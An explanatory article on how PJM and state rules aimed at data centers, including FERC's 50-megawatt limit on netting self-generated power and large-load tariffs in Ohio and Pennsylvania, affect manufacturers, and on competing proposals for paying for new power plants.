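Some rules meant for data centers also apply to factories, mainly new plants with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more and plants that generate more than 50 megawatts of their own power. They mostly don't apply to smaller manufacturers such as Belden and Plaskolite. The associations agree that data centers should pay the costs they cause, but disagree about whether factories need separate rules and how the region should get new power plants.

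### Why factories and data centers share a rate class

Utilities sort customers into rate classes, usually by voltage and peak demand, and set each class's rates to cover the cost of serving it. They rarely consider what a customer uses the power for. Large factories and data centers therefore tend to be in the same class, although a tech company can need 50 times as much power as a large manufacturer, according to Inside Retail.

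Suppose a rate class consists of 20 factories that each need 10 megawatts, and a 500-megawatt data center joins it. The utility spends an extra $35 million a year on lines and substations to serve the data center and divides the cost across the class by peak demand. The data center pays $25 million and the factories pay the other $10 million, or $500,000 each, for equipment they don't need.

A separate class for data centers would prevent this, but regulators generally have to treat customers alike if they cost the same to serve. The owner of a 100-megawatt data center can fairly ask why it should pay more than a 100-megawatt steel mill next door. The usual answers are that data centers are arriving much faster than other customers and that many proposed ones will never open.

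Some rules single out data centers. In November 2026, PJM (2026) proposed requiring data centers and other "large computational loads" to stay connected during grid disturbances. On 22 July, a routine disturbance had led nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers to switch to their own generators without warning, the largest such event in PJM's history. Singling out data centers makes sense when the problem is how they operate, but it is harder to justify when the problem is a shortage of capacity, because a megawatt of peak demand from a steel mill adds as much to the capacity requirement as one from a data center.

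### Charging factories for power they generate themselves

A factory in PJM that generates some of its own power pays for transmission only on the power it draws from the grid. This is called netting, and its rules date from 2004. A plant that needs 80 megawatts at the peak and generates 70 pays for 10.

FERC ordered a change to transmission charges in December 2025 and settled much of the detail on 18 June 2026, though Reuters reported in July that it was proposing to charge such companies for transmission on their own power as well. The *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) limits netting to 50 megawatts at any one site, so the plant in the example would pay for 30 megawatts instead of 10.

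Transmission and capacity each cost PJM's customers very roughly $100,000 a year per megawatt of peak demand, though transmission rates vary by zone. The extra 20 megawatts would add about $2 million a year for transmission and probably a similar amount for capacity, since FERC rejected a power developer's proposal to keep netting for capacity above the limit.

A generator at a plant the size of Belden's or Plaskolite's would be far below 50 megawatts, so the change would not affect it. The factories at risk are big chemical plants, paper mills and steelworks with their own power stations.

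FERC is mainly concerned that when a customer's generator breaks down, PJM has to supply the customer, even though it has not planned the lines or bought the capacity to do so. Other customers pay for the reserves needed for this. PJM told FERC that netting was meant for much smaller users, such as a warehouse with solar panels. But the old rules set no upper limit, so a huge data center with its own power plant could have avoided most of its grid costs.

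Two trade groups, the PJM Industrial Customer Coalition and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America (IECA), replied that FERC had long based transmission charges on actual use. A factory that lowers its peak by switching off machines pays less, so they argued that one that lowers it by running a generator should too. FERC correctly answered that a customer with a generator still has the right to take its full demand from the grid at any time, but a factory that has switched off its machines can also switch them back on.

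The groups argue that on-site generators are worth having in large part because they save on transmission and capacity charges. They warned in January 2026 that FERC's December order could make hundreds of megawatts of existing generation uneconomic, Utility Dive reported. If factories shut those generators down, they would buy more power from a grid that is already short of it. Paul Cicio, IECA's president, said the order would effectively end cogeneration as an option for manufacturers.

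### The exemptions factories sought and what they got

Industrial users asked FERC to set the limit at 200 megawatts or more, arguing that factories below that size were not causing the region's reliability problems. Eastman, a chemical company, has 194 megawatts of generation at its plant in Kingsport, Tennessee. Amtrak joined the industrial groups because it relies on more than 50 megawatts of its own generation to run trains on part of the Northeast Corridor.

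FERC chose 50 megawatts because a higher limit would increase the unplanned demand PJM might have to serve. The power company Constellation thought even 50 was too high, while Crusoe, which develops AI data centers, thought it was too low. Crusoe's position shows the problem with the industrial groups' request, because a 200-megawatt limit based only on size would also have let many data centers keep netting.

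FERC rejected two parts of PJM's plan that would have been harder on factories. PJM wanted to end netting completely at any site over the limit, so a customer serving 50.1 megawatts with its own generator would have lost the whole benefit, while one serving 50 would have kept all of it. PJM also wanted to apply the limit to the generator's size instead of the amount of demand it offset, which would have been harder on some factories because their generators are larger than they can fully use.

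The most valuable exemption lets a factory with a cogeneration plant keep netting without limit if it shows that its own demand stops when its generator does. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026) gives the example of a factory whose production depends on steam from the generator. If the generator fails, production stops too, so the factory doesn't draw replacement power from the grid. FERC said the exemption appeared to address Eastman's concern. A steel mill that could keep its furnaces running on grid power would not qualify.

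The exemption also requires the generator to be a "qualifying facility," a federal status for efficient cogeneration and small renewable plants. The industrial groups told FERC that many generators eligible for that status no longer have it, so some factories may have to apply again. PJM had proposed exempting every qualifying facility that was already netting in December 2025. FERC refused because some of these facilities serve factories that would draw on the grid instead.

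Factories that were already netting by 18 December 2025 can continue until 18 December 2028. If a contract for the arrangement was in effect on the earlier date, they can continue until the contract and any renewals it allows expire. Construction contracts may count, so a generator that wasn't running yet could still be covered. Backup generators that can run only when the grid is under threat don't count toward the 50 megawatts.

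Factories over the limit may also be able to use the new transmission services that FERC created for large customers with power plants next door. A factory could reserve a fixed amount of firm service and pay for transmission and capacity on that amount, if it has equipment to keep it from drawing more. The industrial groups object that a factory using firm service would pay for the most grid power it might ever need, even if its generator seldom fails. The cheaper, interruptible service has to be booked ahead, so it can cover planned maintenance but not a breakdown.

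PJM has proposed starting the new services in June 2029, more than five months after the transition period ends. A factory without a contract or an exemption could pay for transmission on all its demand above the limit during those months. FERC has urged PJM to consider an earlier date.

The rule is settled only in outline. In August, FERC gave PJM until 16 November to file some of the remaining terms, and gave the region's utilities the same deadline for theirs (*Notice of Extension of Time*, 2026). PJM had asked for the time to coordinate the terms with its new rules for large loads, and the PJM Industrial Customer Coalition supported the request. FERC still has to approve the detailed terms, and the order is open to challenge in court.

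### Which factories count as large loads?

At least 10 states have pending rules for data center demand that could also affect manufacturers, according to Inside Retail. Many new large-load tariffs use only a megawatt threshold, CUNY reported in May 2026. The table compares the main rules for factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

| Rule | Customers covered | Factories caught |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's limit on netting | Sites that meet more than 50 MW of their demand with their own power | Large plants with generators, unless exempt |
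| FERC's suggested definition of a large load | New commercial or industrial customers with a peak of 50 MW or more | New steel mills and other very large plants |
| AEP Ohio's data center tariff | New data centers above 25 MW | None |
| Pennsylvania's proposed model tariff | New customers of 50 MW or more | New steel mills and other very large plants |

AEP Ohio's tariff avoids the classification problem by naming data centers. Its 85 percent minimum payment lasts 12 years. Smaller data centers pay less on a sliding scale and existing ones are exempt, according to Axios' *How data centers impact Ohio's electricity prices*. The money helps pay for the transmission lines and other equipment data centers need.

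Pennsylvania's utility commission took a different approach, basing the model tariff it proposed in November 2025 on size. A model tariff is guidance, so its effect on a factory depends on what the factory's utility adopts.

FERC also relied largely on size when it told PJM in June 2026 to justify or change its rules for large loads. Its suggested definition covers a new industrial customer at a single site as well as a new data center. Most new arc furnace mills would probably count. Existing mills would not, but a company planning a major expansion would need to know whether the added demand made it a new customer.

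The same terms can be harder on a factory than on a data center. Suppose a new steel mill contracts for 60 megawatts under a tariff that bills it for at least 85 percent of that amount. If orders collapse and the mill needs only 30 megawatts, it still pays for 51. A data center can also use less power than planned, but once full it tends to run steadily, while a mill's demand rises and falls with the steel market.

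A 50-megawatt rule for all customers would cover the iron foundry of Charlotte Pipe and Foundry, a North Carolina manufacturer, which uses 72 megawatts, but not its plastics plant, which uses 13. Brad Muller, the company's government affairs manager, told CUNY that thresholds should be high enough not to "sweep up big large-load customers like us."

A higher threshold would protect more factories, but it would also exempt more data centers, and developers could split a project into smaller ones to stay below it. A rule that applies only to data centers avoids both problems, as long as regulators can define a data center. It also protects new factories, unlike a rule that exempts only existing customers.

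PJM's rules for large loads are still changing. After FERC rejected most of PJM's August plan, PJM filed a new proposal in November to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Four other grid operators filed their own reforms that month (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). A quicker review could help a manufacturer that wants to build a large plant, even if it has to pay more or make firmer commitments under the same rules.

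### Should factories have their own rules?

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association wants utilities to verify data center demand before building for it, and wants any customer that requires grid upgrades to pay for them up front. It also wants rules that apply fairly to all customers, according to its *FERC Action Reinforces Need to Reject Utility Wish Lists* (2026). Taken literally, that last demand would require a new factory to pay up front for any upgrades it needed, too.

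"Manufacturers are not data centers," IECA's Cicio told Reuters, and he argued that efforts to manage data centers should not affect manufacturers. The PJM Industrial Customer Coalition asked for a 200-megawatt limit on netting, which would have left most factories under the old rules.

The two positions are compatible for existing factories, which need no new equipment and so would owe nothing up front. They conflict over new plants, because a company planning a 100-megawatt steel mill in Ohio would gain from an exemption, but other factories might then have to help pay for the lines that serve it.

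Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, who represents utility customers, is an unusual ally of the state's industrial users. The advocate supported the two trade groups in the netting case and told FERC that existing cogeneration plants in Pennsylvania don't use PJM's markets or transmission system. FERC answered that some of the factories these plants serve would need the grid if the generator failed. The advocate still had a point in asking FERC to concentrate on new data centers, because the change came from them and not from older factories with generators.

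The associations also disagree about which danger is greater. Ryan Augsburger, the Ohio association's president, thinks utilities are overbuilding the grid because of inflated forecasts. He told CUNY, "Don't look at the data center, look at the utility company." Philip Bell, president of the Steel Manufacturers Association, whose members operate more than 100 electric steel mills, is more worried about a "structural shortage of firm energy."

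If overstated forecasts are the main problem, regulators should be slower to approve new lines and PJM should buy less capacity. But that caution could leave steel mills short of power if the main problem is supply. Requiring data centers to commit money early would help with both problems, because it would discourage speculative projects and help pay for the equipment that real ones need.

That is one reason many manufacturers want data centers to supply their own power. Cicio warned that utilities might resist this because they earn less when they build less. Utilities in Ohio and Pennsylvania mainly own wires, not power plants, so he would be right there if a data center's own plant reduced the need for new lines. But a data center that still relied on the grid for backup would need many of the same lines.

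Few manufacturers want to stop data centers altogether. Muller said Charlotte Pipe did not oppose them in principle but didn't want to pay for them. An association's members may include a brickmaker that gets only higher bills from data centers and companies that sell them steel, construction machinery or cooling equipment. All of these members can support asking data centers to pay their own way, but a call for a moratorium would divide them.

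### How should the region pay for new power plants?

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association wants to repair PJM's market. In its *'PJM Is Broken,' OMA Warns on Power Costs* (2025), Augsburger called for new leadership at PJM and immediate reform. The association wants PJM to connect power plants faster and stop relying on inflated forecasts, so that high prices attract new supply. Plant owners would still bear the risk of a bad investment. But faster connections would not make turbines cheaper or give investors a price that lasts more than one year.

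In July 2026, Michael Kurtz, a lawyer for the Ohio Energy Group, an association of large industrial power users, proposed splitting the capacity market in two (Kurtz 2026, *Bifurcated Capacity Market Under PJM Path A Option 2*). Existing plants would stay in the yearly auction, with its price cap and floor. A separate auction would offer new plants long-term contracts with no price cap, and PJM would decide how much new capacity to buy and of what kind. Customers would pay a blend of the two auctions' prices.

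The case for this depends on how expensive new plants have become. PJM estimated that developers of new combined-cycle gas plants might need between $633 and $2,070 per megawatt-day. If PJM paid every plant $633, factories' capacity charges would nearly double, but Kurtz would have PJM pay that price only to new plants.

He uses the December 2025 auction as an example. PJM bought 134,478 megawatts and fell about 6,500 short, so new plants filling the gap would make up 4.6 percent of the total. If existing plants earned the capped price of $333.44, the blended price would be between about $347 and $414. The hypothetical factory with a 10-megawatt peak would pay roughly $50,000 to $270,000 more a year.

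The blended price would rise as new plants replaced old ones. If new plants made up a fifth of supply at $1,000, the blended price would be about $467, even with the rest still capped.

Owners of existing plants would object to being paid much less than new plants for the same service. Some might close their plants or sell their power elsewhere. Kurtz thinks this unlikely, because capacity in the neighboring Midwestern market costs only about $116 to $126 per megawatt-day and exporting power requires expensive transmission. If an existing plant needed more money, PJM could raise the price floor or pay the owner's costs directly. That would probably still cost less than paying every plant the price paid to new ones, though each payment would reduce the savings.

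Investors might also worry that their plant would become an existing one under a cap when its contract ends, and they could ask for a higher price during the contract to compensate. FERC would have to decide whether paying old and new plants differently was justified.

The market monitor would have data centers buy new capacity for themselves in a separate auction. Kurtz would instead separate new power plants from existing ones, and factories would share the cost of the new plants. PJM's one-time backstop purchase would remain separate. If that purchase didn't cover all the growth from data centers, factories could help pay for the rest.

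He also criticizes an alternative in which suppliers would have to arrange most of their capacity years ahead through private contracts. Ohio's utilities can't predict how many customers they will have to supply, because customers can switch suppliers at any time. With capacity scarce, plant owners would have more bargaining power, and regulators would not see or approve the prices.

Allowing utilities to build power plants again would give developers the most certainty, because regulators could let utilities recover the cost from customers over decades. Factories would pay the average cost of old and new plants instead of a single market price for all plants. But if a plant were built for data centers that never came, factories would have to keep paying for it. Ohio law bars utilities from owning power plants, as Kurtz notes, so the legislature would have to change the law first. Augsburger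 complains that utilities already build too much, so his association would probably be hard to persuade.

### The replies from utilities and data centers

The region's main utilities, including AEP, FirstEnergy, PPL and Duke, supported the 50-megawatt limit on netting. They argued that it matched PJM's definition of a large load and left out customers with relatively little effect on the grid. But they agreed with manufacturers that FERC should protect generators that had been running for years and projects that were well under way. FERC protected only those with contracts.

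The Data Center Coalition opposed AEP Ohio's tariff as "a stark departure" from the solutions in other major data center markets. More broadly, it tells manufacturers that its members will pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. Aaron Tinjum, the coalition's vice president of energy, says data centers also help pay the grid's existing fixed costs, which can lower other customers' rates, according to The Highland County Press' *Ohio manufacturers urge federal regulators to ‘retool’ energy markets*.

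In PJM, any such saving is small compared with what data centers add to capacity charges. The Ohio association wrote to FERC in November 2026 asking that data centers contract and pay up front for power generation as well as infrastructure. This would protect factories more, provided the new power plants opened no later than the data centers.

In June the association criticized a rushed attempt to pass Ohio's Substitute House Bill 646, which it saw as a list of what utilities wanted, presented as customer protection. The legislature left for its summer recess without passing a data center bill, but House Speaker Matt Huffman has since said lawmakers are still working on one.
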